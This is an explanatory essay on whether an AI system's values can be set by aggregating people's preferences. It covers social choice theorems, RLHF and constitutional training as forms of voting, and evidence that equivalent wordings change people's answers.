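# Specifying AI values by aggregating preferences, and the dependence of the result on framing

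## Preferences, aggregation rules and frames

AI developers have to decide how their systems should behave on matters where people disagree. Some proposals would settle this by collecting people's preferences, judgments or principles and combining them with a rule such as majority vote. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, goes back to the eighteenth century. Psychologists have found that people often give different answers to equivalent wordings of the same question. Anyone who wants to set an AI system's values by vote has to deal with both bodies of work.

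In an invented example, a developer runs an assistant that answers health questions. When users ask about the dose of a medicine, the assistant could either answer directly or send them to a pharmacist. Tests suggest that 90 of every 100 direct answers are correct and 10 are wrong. The developer asks 2,000 members of the public to vote on which policy to use, and splits them at random into two halves. One half reads that 90 users in 100 will get a correct answer, and 62 per cent of that half vote for direct answers. The other half reads that 10 users in 100 will get a wrong answer, and only 41 per cent vote for direct answers. Both texts state the same fact, and the random split makes it very unlikely that the halves differ much in outlook. The developer has counted both votes correctly, but the results don't establish which policy the public favours.

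### Preferences, profiles and rules

In social choice theory, a preference is usually a ranking. Each person orders the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. The ranking must be complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (someone who puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z). A profile is the full list of individual answers, here one ranking per person. An aggregation rule is a function from a profile to a collective choice, ranking or set of judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* adds that a rule in this sense is only the mapping from inputs to outputs. Under a given rule, two votes with the same profile have the same result, so the wording on the ballot paper can affect the result only by changing people's answers.

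Majority rule has a strong case when there are two options, because Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must accept every possible profile. The result must not depend on which person gave which answer (anonymity). The rule must treat the two options alike, so that reversing every vote reverses the result. Finally, a vote that moves towards an option must never hurt that option, and must break a tie in its favour. The developer of the health assistant used majority rule on each half of the public. None of May's conditions concerns the text that the voters read, so majority rule can meet all four and still give opposite results for the two texts.

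With three or more options, "what the majority wants" becomes ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through an example with 21 voters and four candidates. The example would work equally well if the candidates were four replies drafted by an AI system for a user.

| Number of voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 5 | A | C | B | D |
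| 7 | B | D | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | D | A |

Plurality rule counts only first places. A wins with 8, against 7 for B and 6 for C, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last. Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time. C wins because it beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Theorists call an option that beats every other in this way a Condorcet winner. The Borda rule scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the other options on the list. With four options, that comes to 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and none for the last. B wins with 44 points, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20. B loses to C by one vote in the pairwise comparison, but it has the higher Borda score because all 21 voters put B above D, while only 14 put C above D.

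The same profile therefore yields three different winners, depending on the rule. Framing can add further variation by changing the answers that make up the profile before any rule is applied.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority voting has a defect of its own, which Condorcet discovered in 1785. Take three voters with these rankings:

- Voter 1: A, then B, then C.
- Voter 2: B, then C, then A.
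- Voter 3: C, then A, then B.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the group has no coherent ranking even though each voter does. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

Kenneth Arrow, an economist, showed in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He listed conditions that a method for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking might have to meet, and asked which methods meet them all. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, the conditions are these:

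- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every logically possible profile of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group shares whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how individuals order x and y.

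Arrow's theorem is that, with more than two options, no rule meets all five.

Pairwise majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as the cycle shows, and the Borda rule fails independence. In a 15-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ballots give options 4 points for first place down to 1 for last, and option z leads x by 52 points to 51. One voter then changes her ballot from y, x, z, w to x, y, w, z. She still prefers x to z, and the other 14 ballots are unchanged, but moving y and w on her ballot puts x ahead of z by 52 points to 51.

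Theorists have tried to avoid this problem by weakening one condition or another. Duncan Black showed that cycles disappear if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes options less the further they lie from a favourite point. This gives up unrestricted domain, and whether real opinions fit this pattern is an empirical question. For rankings in general, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws the usual conclusion that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes requires weakening independence, as most familiar rules for three or more options do.

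### How people's judgments reach an AI system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards outputs preferred by annotators, the people who judge model outputs to produce training data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function r that scores outputs by how much it predicts annotators will prefer them. The usual assumption is that the share of annotators who prefer response y to response y′ equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). Equal scores correspond to an even split, and a one-point lead for y corresponds to about 73 per cent preferring it. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn a high expected score, minus a penalty for drifting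 far from the model as it was before this stage. The reward model gives each response a single score even when annotators disagree, so fitting it is a way of aggregating their preferences. Under idealised conditions, this aggregation rule orders responses as the Borda rule would. Framing can alter the outcome by changing how annotators compare responses. If new instructions, equivalent to the old ones, turned 73 per cent for y into 27 per cent, y's one-point lead would become a one-point deficit, and training would favour y′ instead.

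Constitutional AI moves the human contribution from single comparisons to general principles. A constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train or guide an AI system. Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and Conitzer and colleagues describe its two kinds of training data. To make the first kind, the developer has a model answer a prompt, draws a principle from the constitution, asks the model to revise its answer in light of that principle, and repeats this several times. The prompt and the last revision become a training example. To make the second kind, the developer gives a separate model a prompt, some of the principles, and two answers labelled (A) and (B). The developer then uses the probability the model assigns to each label to train a reward model, which plays the same part as in RLHF. The first constitution was an ad hoc list for research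 purposes. A developer who wants a more representative one has to combine many people's proposals, so Halpern and colleagues observe that the constitution is also a product of aggregation.

### What a frame is and where it can enter

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, held that rational choice requires that preferences not reverse when the frame changes. They defined a decision frame as a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. This conception depends on both how the problem is formulated and the person's norms and habits. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, separates this broad notion from a narrower one that covers only redescriptions of the same problem.

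A definition close to the strict notion suits the study of aggregation, but it must also cover how a developer records the answers. A frame is one of several equivalent ways of asking a question or representing the answers. Framing dependence is a change in an individual or collective answer when only the frame changes. The frames must be equivalent because new information can also change an answer. If the second text about the health assistant had added that some wrong doses are fatal, for example, a different vote would not have been a sign of framing dependence.

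A frame can enter in four places: the wording, the list of options, the form of the answer and the choice of basic propositions.

Wording is a familiar source of framing effects. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, Arrow (1981) reported a then-unpublished experiment in which physicians chose between surgery and radiation for certain cancers. One group read the chances of surviving the treatment, the first year and the first five years, and 84 per cent chose surgery. Another group read the same information as the chances of dying at each stage, which are one minus the chances of survival, and 50 per cent chose surgery.

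The list of options can change without changing the substance of the choice. A clone is an option identical or nearly identical to another on the list. Language models often produce clones. A developer who samples ten responses to a prompt may get six paraphrases of one answer and four responses that say something else. Annotators who see only one of the paraphrases alongside the other four responses have the same substantive choice as annotators who see all ten. But a rule that scores each option against every other option may give different results for the two lists.

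The form of the answer also matters. People can pick one of two options, rank several, rate each on a scale or name a price. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked subjects to choose between two gambles and also to name the sure payment they would find as good as each gamble. Subjects often chose the gamble for which they had named the lower payment. Natalie Gold and Christian List count such differences of method as framing, and Grüne-Yanoff lists them under procedural framing. The equivalence is weaker here than with survival and death rates, since a price or a rating carries information about strength of preference that a bare choice does not. But choices and prices both imply a ranking of the gambles, and in these cases the two rankings conflicted.

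Finally, a developer who asks about propositions has to choose which ones to treat as basic. Suppose the propositions are that the assistant should give gambling advice to adults, that it should give it to teenagers, and that it should treat the two groups alike. Yes-or-no answers to any two of these settle the third, so the developer can put any two to a vote and derive the other. The choice of which two can change the collective result even though no respondent's opinion changes, because majority voting on connected propositions can produce judgments that contradict one another. Theorists call this problem, which List reviews, the discursive dilemma.

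The four places need different remedies, because people change their answers in only some of them. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, lists framing, mood and previously seen examples among the reasons one annotator may give different feedback at different times. This describes the effects of wording and form of answer well, and a developer might hope to reduce them with better questions or more careful annotators. More careful annotators would not help with the choice of basic propositions, which can change the result even when every opinion is stable and coherent.

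### Why Arrow's theorem is a different difficulty

Framing dependence is a separate problem from the one in Arrow's theorem, which writers on AI alignment often cite when they discuss disagreement among annotators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow's problem arises only once the alternatives and the people are fixed, and the question is how to turn the people's rankings, whatever they are, into a collective ranking. The formal set-up does not include how the alternatives were described when the rankings were elicited.

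Either difficulty can occur without the other. The vote on the health assistant has only two options, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it, yet the two halves of the public still reach opposite decisions. Condorcet's cycle remains even if none of the three voters would change their ranking under a different wording.

Arrow was aware of the gap. In his 1981 address he called it a basic element of rationality that a choice should depend on the set of available options, "independently of how that set is described". He called this extensionality, a term from logic. In his example, a consumer's income and all prices double. The description of the budget changes, but the consumer can still buy exactly the same goods, and economists take it as an axiom that the consumer will buy what they bought before. Arrow then cited the physicians' choices of treatment as evidence that the axiom fails. Social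 choice theory assumes a similar stability when it treats each person as having one ranking of the options.

The two difficulties are most closely related in the choice of which options to list. Independence of irrelevant alternatives compares two profiles of rankings over the same list, so it does not cover adding or removing options, even though it resembles a ban on being swayed by extra ones. Arrow blurred this point by illustrating the condition with a candidate who dies after the poll. In that example, an option becomes unavailable while the voters' rankings presumably stay the same, whereas the formal condition concerns rankings that differ. A guarantee that adding clones, or near-identical options, will not sway the result therefore needs a separate condition.

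### The argument from framing

The case that framing makes against specifying an AI system's values by aggregation has four steps:

1. Aggregation specifies values only if the result does not turn on an arbitrary choice among equivalent frames.
2. Individual answers, or their representation, do change between equivalent frames.
3. No acceptable rule removes the dependence.
4. So aggregation alone does not specify an AI's values.

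The reason for step 1 is that if the developer of the health assistant can obtain either policy by choosing one text over the other, the policy reflects that choice at least as much as it reflects the public. This argument depends heavily on the choice being "arbitrary", though. There may be good grounds for preferring one of the texts, or for showing people both, and a result that depends on a well-chosen frame is more defensible than one that depends on how a text happened to be drafted.

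The evidence from physicians and gamblers supports step 2, but a change in individual answers need not change the collective result. If the share of physicians choosing surgery had fallen from 84 per cent to 60, a majority would still have chosen it. People may also change their answers in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel out. The argument needs equivalent frames to reverse collective decisions, and how often they do so is a separate question from how often they change individual answers.

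Step 3 depends on the word "acceptable", because some rules do remove the dependence on framing. A rule that returns the same ranking whatever people answer is unaffected by framing, but it is useless for aggregating preferences. Dictatorship doesn't remove the dependence, because the dictator's own answers may change with the wording. More generally, a rule receives only a profile, so if two wordings produce different profiles, it can give the same result for both only by ignoring the difference between them. In another population, the same difference might reflect a real difference of opinion. A developer could instead give the rule each person's answers under both wordings, which changes the problem and may make it easier.

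An impossibility theorem that covers every logically possible profile does not show that a rule will go wrong on the profile a particular public gives on a particular matter. Black's result on options along a line shows how much can change when opinions have some structure. The argument bears on an actual AI system only if the changes in step 2 and the failure of rules in step 3 occur on the questions its developer needs to settle.

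The conclusion applies only to aggregation by itself. Aggregating preferences might still produce a specification if a developer has defensible grounds for one wording, or if a group of citizens agrees on the wording before voting, but those grounds or that agreement would then partly determine the specification.

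## Proposals to specify an AI's values by aggregation

Proposals to specify an AI's values by aggregation differ mainly in whether they aggregate the preferences people would have under better conditions, the comparisons people make between model outputs, or the principles people support.

### Idealised preferences

The most ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed it as a goal for a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human. In Yudkowsky's opening example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose under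 better conditions, such as knowing more.

Under CEV, the AI would model what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. It would act where the results agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggests that a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. A preference is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement before bringing about a specific outcome than before preventing one. If people's volitions proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would stop or call a programmer.

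Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, but discussion of the idea continued. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves CEV for developers who can already align an AI reliably with very complicated goals, which rules it out for a first attempt. It also covers cases where people's volitions differ. Nearly everyone would object to an AI that killed them to make paperclips, so an AI following CEV should prevent that. It should leave pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree on them.

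### Comparisons between outputs

Developers who use RLHF already collect comparisons between outputs. Halpern and colleagues show why the resulting reward model behaves like the Borda rule under idealised conditions. Suppose the developer knows what share of people prefer each response to each other response, and the reward model can give any response any score. The scores that fit best then satisfy this equation for every response y:

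average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = average over z of the share who prefer y to z

Here z ranges over the responses that y might be compared with. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, written as a share. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

The Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses. Critics object that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

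Before fitting the reward model, many developers keep only the majority's answer for each pair of responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that this step changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. In the earlier example with 21 voters, C would then win instead of B.

Training a language model also differs from an election. Annotators compare only a tiny sample of possible responses, and the reward model has to generalise to other responses, prompts and people. The public then uses the trained language model, whose behaviour may depend strongly on small differences in reward. In the idealised case, if the reward for response y is 0.1 higher than for response y′, training multiplies the odds of y against y′ by e^(0.1β), where β sets how strongly training favours higher reward. The factor is about 1.1 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is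 30. A change of wording that slightly shifts annotators' answers could therefore have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

### Principles

People can also vote on the principles in a constitution, as members of the public did in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Related proposals are to build a "moral graph" of the values that people consider wiser in particular situations, or to have the people affected by an AI system agree on standards for its role.

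Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, defends the use of principles because people with different moral views can support the same principle for different reasons. Developers need to find principles that such people consider fair, and can do so without first settling which moral theory is true. Gabriel warns, however, that this agreement may be shallow. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which Jobin and colleagues found convergence on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but substantial differences over what the principles meant. Some people think fairness concerns only procedures, while others think it also concerns who benefits. If both groups vote for "be fair", the AI still lacks an instruction for the cases that divide them. Principles can also conflict, and as Halpern and colleagues note, someone must use discretion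 to resolve the conflict.

### The case for aggregation

Defenders of aggregation start from the fact that people disagree. Standard RLHF treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Halpern and colleagues accept that this has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. But when annotators have different values, there is no shared truth to recover, and fitting a reward model settles the dispute whether or not the developer intended it to. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as an opaque or flawed form of aggregation. A developer who trains on human feedback therefore cannot avoid aggregation, but can choose the rule deliberately and publish it.

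Conitzer and colleagues expect a more principled choice to have three benefits. The system would be fairer because it took account of more people, more accurate on matters of fact because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important, and more widely accepted. They would apply the same care to earlier stages, for instance by choosing annotators with the methods used to make citizens' assemblies representative. They also want feedback that is natural to give, informative about people's values, and usable in training. Sorting responses alphabetically, for example, would be natural and usable but would reveal nothing about anyone's values.

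Fairness is also the main argument for CEV. Yudkowsky held that the programmers of a superintelligent AI deserve no more of a vote than anyone else. Arbital adds that people who disagree about values may still agree on a procedure, as two scientists who disagree about an electron's mass can agree to settle it by experiment. The analogy is imperfect because the scientists expect a correct experiment to give one answer, while people may not expect questions about values to have one.

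The argument from accuracy is strongest on factual questions, such as the right dose of a medicine. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises a problem with applying it to questions of value. To claim that a crowd gives better answers, one needs a standard for "better". If the standard is the crowd's own view, the claim is circular. If it is some other ethical view, the designer has already chosen that view without consulting the crowd.

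### What designers must settle first

Baum's main argument is that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to discover, because the result depends on how someone constructs it. Designers must make three decisions:

1. Standing: whose values count?
2. Measurement: how will the designers find out what those values are?
3. Aggregation: how will they combine them?

Designers cannot avoid these decisions by leaving them to the AI. To find out whose values people think should count, or how to elicit or combine those values, an AI would already need to know whose opinions to consult, how to elicit them and how to combine them. Democracies face the same problem when they decide who may vote. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

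Decisions about standing can have large effects. One study cited by Baum found that the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers programmed them. A car that learns from its occupants may drive fast, and the pollution harms everyone else. Voting rules commonly exclude children, yet about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. People who do not yet exist have no say unless designers give them one, and they may eventually far outnumber people alive today.

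The rule for combining views matters just as much. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever interacted with it, so a few persistent users taught it to produce obscenities that many others did not want. Baum suggests that giving each person one vote might have worked better.

Suppose that, under CEV, representatives of different volitions bargain over what a superintelligent AI should do, and that a lottery gives one person total control if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg noticed a danger in this arrangement. Imagine that 1 per cent of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and that this outcome is 100 times as bad for the others as a good future is good. If a good future has a value of 1, the lottery's expected value for the others is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1 per cent all the resources in return for a promise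 of no harm. In a note added to the Arbital account in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use such a lottery as the starting point for bargaining.

A defender of CEV can reply that the procedure may correct itself. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people's volitions as they would wish, and to be able to rewrite the procedure to match. If many different starting points led to the same final procedure, the designers' first choices would matter little. The history of women's suffrage gives this reply some support, since a restricted electorate did vote to widen itself. But the change depended on the men who already had the vote, and an initial group might never choose to include the people it left out. Baum's argument establishes that designers must make the first decisions, but not how far those decisions fix the final result, which may vary from one procedure to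 another.

Baum concludes that consulting society can reduce how much designers impose their own views but cannot eliminate it. He also thinks these three decisions may matter more than whether to consult society at all. For example, a designer who programs an AI to maximise welfare must also decide whether future people count. If they do, the result may be much the same AI as one built by a designer who gives future people a vote.

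### Framing as a problem of measurement

Baum argues that if each person had one consistent set of values, different ways of measuring those values would give roughly the same result. His main evidence that the results differ comes from a 2002 review by Frederick and colleagues of 41 studies of time preference, which is how much people value present gains and losses compared with future ones. Economists express this as a discount rate. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit next year counts for about 95 per cent of the same benefit today. The studies reported rates from −6 per cent, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which the future counts for nothing.

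Baum attributes much of this variation to the researchers' procedures. Some of it reflects differences in what the studies asked about, such as money or health, so framing does not account for the whole range. The range does show how much a designer could influence an AI's attitude to the future by choosing one study's method over another's.

Measuring someone's values also involves more than framing a question. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that watched her drive would learn to go quickly, while one that asked her how people should drive would learn to save energy. The results differ because what she does can differ from what she thinks she ought to do, not because one question was framed in two ways. This conflict exists within her own values, before anyone combines them with other people's. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics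 and AI Alignment*, draw a related distinction between moral aggregation, which includes combining different values, and social aggregation, which deals with differences between people.

Framing can enter in four places. Two of them, wording and the form of the answer, clearly belong to measurement. The list of options belongs partly to measurement. Conitzer and colleagues treat the choice of options as a separate decision problem, since people could compare two sample responses, write the response they would prefer, or even compare probability distributions over responses. The choice of basic propositions lies between measurement and aggregation, because it determines which questions people answer but affects the result through the way majority voting combines the answers.

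Designers could deal with conflicting measurements by choosing the method that gives the better result. Baum compares this to making organ donation the default, which increases the number of donors while leaving everyone free to opt out. To do the same for self-driving cars, designers would have to decide whether speed or energy saving is better, which is the kind of ethical judgement they had hoped to leave to the public.

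Another is to idealise people's preferences, as CEV does. This could remove framing effects that come from haste or from failing to see that two texts are equivalent. In the vote on the health assistant, for example, someone who noticed the equivalence might choose the same policy whichever text they read. But designers would still have to choose how to idealise preferences. Baum asks whether people should reflect alone or in groups, and for how long. He also doubts that reflection always improves people's values, citing the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that it is wrong to have children. That example is weaker than Baum suggests, since Baum needs an independent reason to think Benatar's considered view is worse than the one he started with.

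Idealisation can itself depend on framing. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helpful AI might explain that these preferences are circular and predict what the person would then ask for, but the prediction might vary widely with how the AI explained the problem. In that case, Arbital recommends falling back on another method, such as offering all three toppings at once, measuring which one the person enjoys most, or letting the person choose. Any of these would do for pizza, but on a question such as how much weight an AI should give to future generations, the methods could lead to very different policies, and someone would have to choose between them.

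### Gabriel's assessment of social choice

Gabriel distinguishes two ways of using social choice in alignment. In one, which he calls the aggregationist approach, an AI continuously collects people's ethical preferences and combines them to guide its decisions. He considers the obstacles "formidable". People's preferences are often inconsistent, and their ethical beliefs vary with how a choice is framed. Impossibility theorems also limit what any rule for combining preferences can achieve. Citing Baum, he adds that social choice seems unable to settle the deeper questions of whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

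Some of Gabriel's objections would remain even if framing had no effect. People who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little, and some people want to harm others. A survey could record such preferences accurately, with the same result under every wording, without showing that an AI should satisfy them. Gabriel concludes that observing what people choose or believe is not enough to work out what an AI ought to do.

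Gabriel is more hopeful about a democratic approach, in which people discuss and vote on an AI's fundamental principles and delegate lower-level matters. Voting can confer legitimacy on the principles because the people subject to them have also endorsed them. This approach must still settle who should vote, in what forum and by what rule, and it still faces the paradoxes of social choice. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Gabriel expects no perfect system and regards the design of such rules as an art. His view therefore supports judging particular procedures by how well they work, rather than rejecting them all for being imperfect.

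### Mishra's impossibility argument

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Abhilash Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to annotators who rank model outputs, and concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train an AI through RLHF while treating all annotators equally. But the Borda rule and pairwise majority voting both treat annotators equally, and each gives up only one of Arrow's conditions. Impossibility theorems rule out combinations of conditions, so a developer who can justify giving up one condition can still aggregate their preferences. Mishra is right that several rules then remain and that developers need a reason to choose one.

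His second argument uses a theorem that Sen published in 1970, often called the liberal paradox. Sen proved that no rule can at once accept every profile, respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide some private matter for themselves.

Mishra illustrates the theorem with three statements about a political party, but the rankings he prints do not produce a conflict, because one of the statements satisfies all of Sen's conditions. In a clearer, invented example, an assistant can tell crude jokes to Anna only, to Ben only, or to neither. Anna dislikes the jokes, but would rather hear them herself than have Ben enjoy them. Ben likes the jokes, but thinks Anna needs them more.

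| Person | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Neither | Anna only | Ben only |
| Ben | Anna only | Ben only | Neither |

"Neither" and "Anna only" differ only in what Anna hears, so her preference should decide between them, and it rules out "Anna only". For the same reason, Ben's preference for "Ben only" rules out "neither". But both prefer "Anna only" to "Ben only", so respect for unanimous preferences rules out "Ben only" as well, which leaves no option.

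Mishra concludes that developers cannot democratically build a single AI that respects everyone's private preferences, and that any AI trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The second claim does not follow from Sen's theorem, which shows that the conditions conflict for some profiles but not how often such profiles occur or how many users they affect. Even in the example, the developer could let Anna and Ben each control their own settings, which would lead to "Ben only". That outcome overrides a unanimous preference, but the preference depends on what each of them wants the other to hear. Gabriel argues that automatically counting people's preferences about how others behave can restrict those others' freedom, which gives the developer a reason to override the unanimous preference here.

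Mishra's practical proposals do not depend on his strongest claims. He recommends building systems for narrower groups of users and publishing the voting rule in each system's model card, a document that describes how a model works and how its developers trained it. To let outsiders check for framing dependence, developers would also have to publish the instructions that annotators read, the options they saw and the form in which they answered.

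## Changes in wording and the answers people give

To test whether wording changes people's answers, psychologists can give each of two equivalent texts to a separate group and compare the groups' answers, or give both texts to the same people and count how many change their answers. The best-known experiment used separate groups.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 read how many people each programme would save, while another group of 155 read how many would die.

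| Programme | Text about lives saved | Chose it | Text about deaths | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Risky | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two programmes. In a vote, the certain programme would have won easily under one wording and lost easily under the other.

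Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky choices. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Readers of the first text start from 600 deaths. Saving 200 people seems to them more than a third as good as saving 600, so they tend to choose the certain programme. Readers of the second text start from no deaths and tend to choose the gamble, because 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600.

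Such effects persisted when real money was at stake. In another of their experiments, participants knew that one in ten of them would play for cash. One group considered a game with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, where they could take a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74 per cent chose the $30. Another group chose directly between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45. The overall odds were the same, but only 42 per cent chose the chance of $30.

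FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists four replications of experiments from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper in its replication atlas and records all four as successful. In one of them, Otterbring and colleagues (2021) found the disease effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

A more serious doubt is whether the two texts are equivalent. David Mandel argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme better in the first text than in the second. In response, Joe and Leif (2013) ran a replication and reported in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, that the effect persists with precise wording. The effect does depend on leaving half of the description unstated. According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, it disappeared when James Druckman (2001) told people both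 that 200 would be saved and that 400 would die, though it is unclear why.

### The size of the effect in moral judgments

An AI's values involve many moral questions besides epidemics. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. In each experiment, researchers described the same options in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost, and asked participants to judge matters such as harm, fairness or honesty. The analysis left out choices that affected only the person choosing, such as whether to have an operation.

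Across experiments with separate groups, the groups' average answers differed by an average of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). This estimate is probably too high, because small studies with small effects were missing from the literature and many published results were only just statistically significant. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 estimated results to stand in for the missing studies, the average effect fell to d = 0.22.

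For a question with two options, a standard formula converts these effect sizes into vote shares. If support averages 50 per cent across the two wordings, d = 0.50 means about 61 per cent support under one wording and 39 per cent under the other, while d = 0.22 means about 55 and 45 per cent. If support averages around 70 per cent, d = 0.22 means about 74 and 66 per cent, so the same option wins under both wordings. An effect of ordinary size can therefore reverse a close vote but not a lopsided one. By the same conversion, the original disease experiment had an effect of about 1.2, far above the average.

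Even a large framing effect may leave the majority choice unchanged. In *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money*, participants choosing for lives took the gamble 42 per cent of the time when the options were described as losses and 18 per cent when they were described as gains, so the safe option was more common in both cases. With money, the rates were 65 and 27 per cent, so the more common choice changed from the gamble to the safe option.

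Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues classified by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, so the evidence is also narrower than the number of experiments suggests. The other scenarios did show an effect, and the average effect was not significantly smaller when no lives were at risk (0.43) than when lives were (0.51). But developers have little direct evidence of how much wording will affect the answers to a question such as whether an assistant should discuss religion.

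Experiments with separate groups also do not show how many people would answer differently under the other wording. An earlier meta-analysis by Demaree-Cotton (2016) concluded that about 80 per cent of people's moral intuitions would stay the same. McDonald and colleagues object that this figure comes from subtracting one group's percentage from the other's, which gives only the net change. In the disease problem, 72 per cent chose the certain programme under one text and 22 per cent under the other. At least 50 per cent of people would therefore choose differently under the two texts, and as many as 94 per cent could, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

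When the wording of a question changes, the effect on a majority vote depends on the net change in people's answers. To learn whether individuals have stable views, researchers must ask the same people twice, and only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis used this method.

### Random error, constructed preferences and non-attitudes

People's answers can vary for several reasons, which call for different remedies. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF captures genuine preferences, applies psychology and political science research on this variation to AI training. In such training, an annotator might have to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer a prompt.

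Even if the annotator has a settled view of 70, she might enter 66 one day and 73 the next. This random error has no consistent direction, so the average of many ratings will approach 70.

Another annotator might have no existing view and form one while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. This is called a constructed preference. A prompt that mentions alarms might make him think of accidents and enter 85, while an equivalent prompt in drier language might lead him to enter 55. Averaging many ratings for each wording would not remove the difference. The political scientist John Zaller explained such shifts by arguing that people hold many considerations on a topic, some on each side, and answer from the few on their minds at the time.

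A third annotator might have no opinion but enter a number because the task requires one. Researchers call such a response a non-attitude. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers. Respondents without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The distribution of answers can change sharply when a survey offers "I don't know".

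A developer cannot distinguish these cases using a single rating. Repeating an identical question can expose random error and non-attitudes, and changing the wording can expose constructed preferences, though wording can also sway people who have no opinion. Neither test would detect that one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because each would answer consistently.

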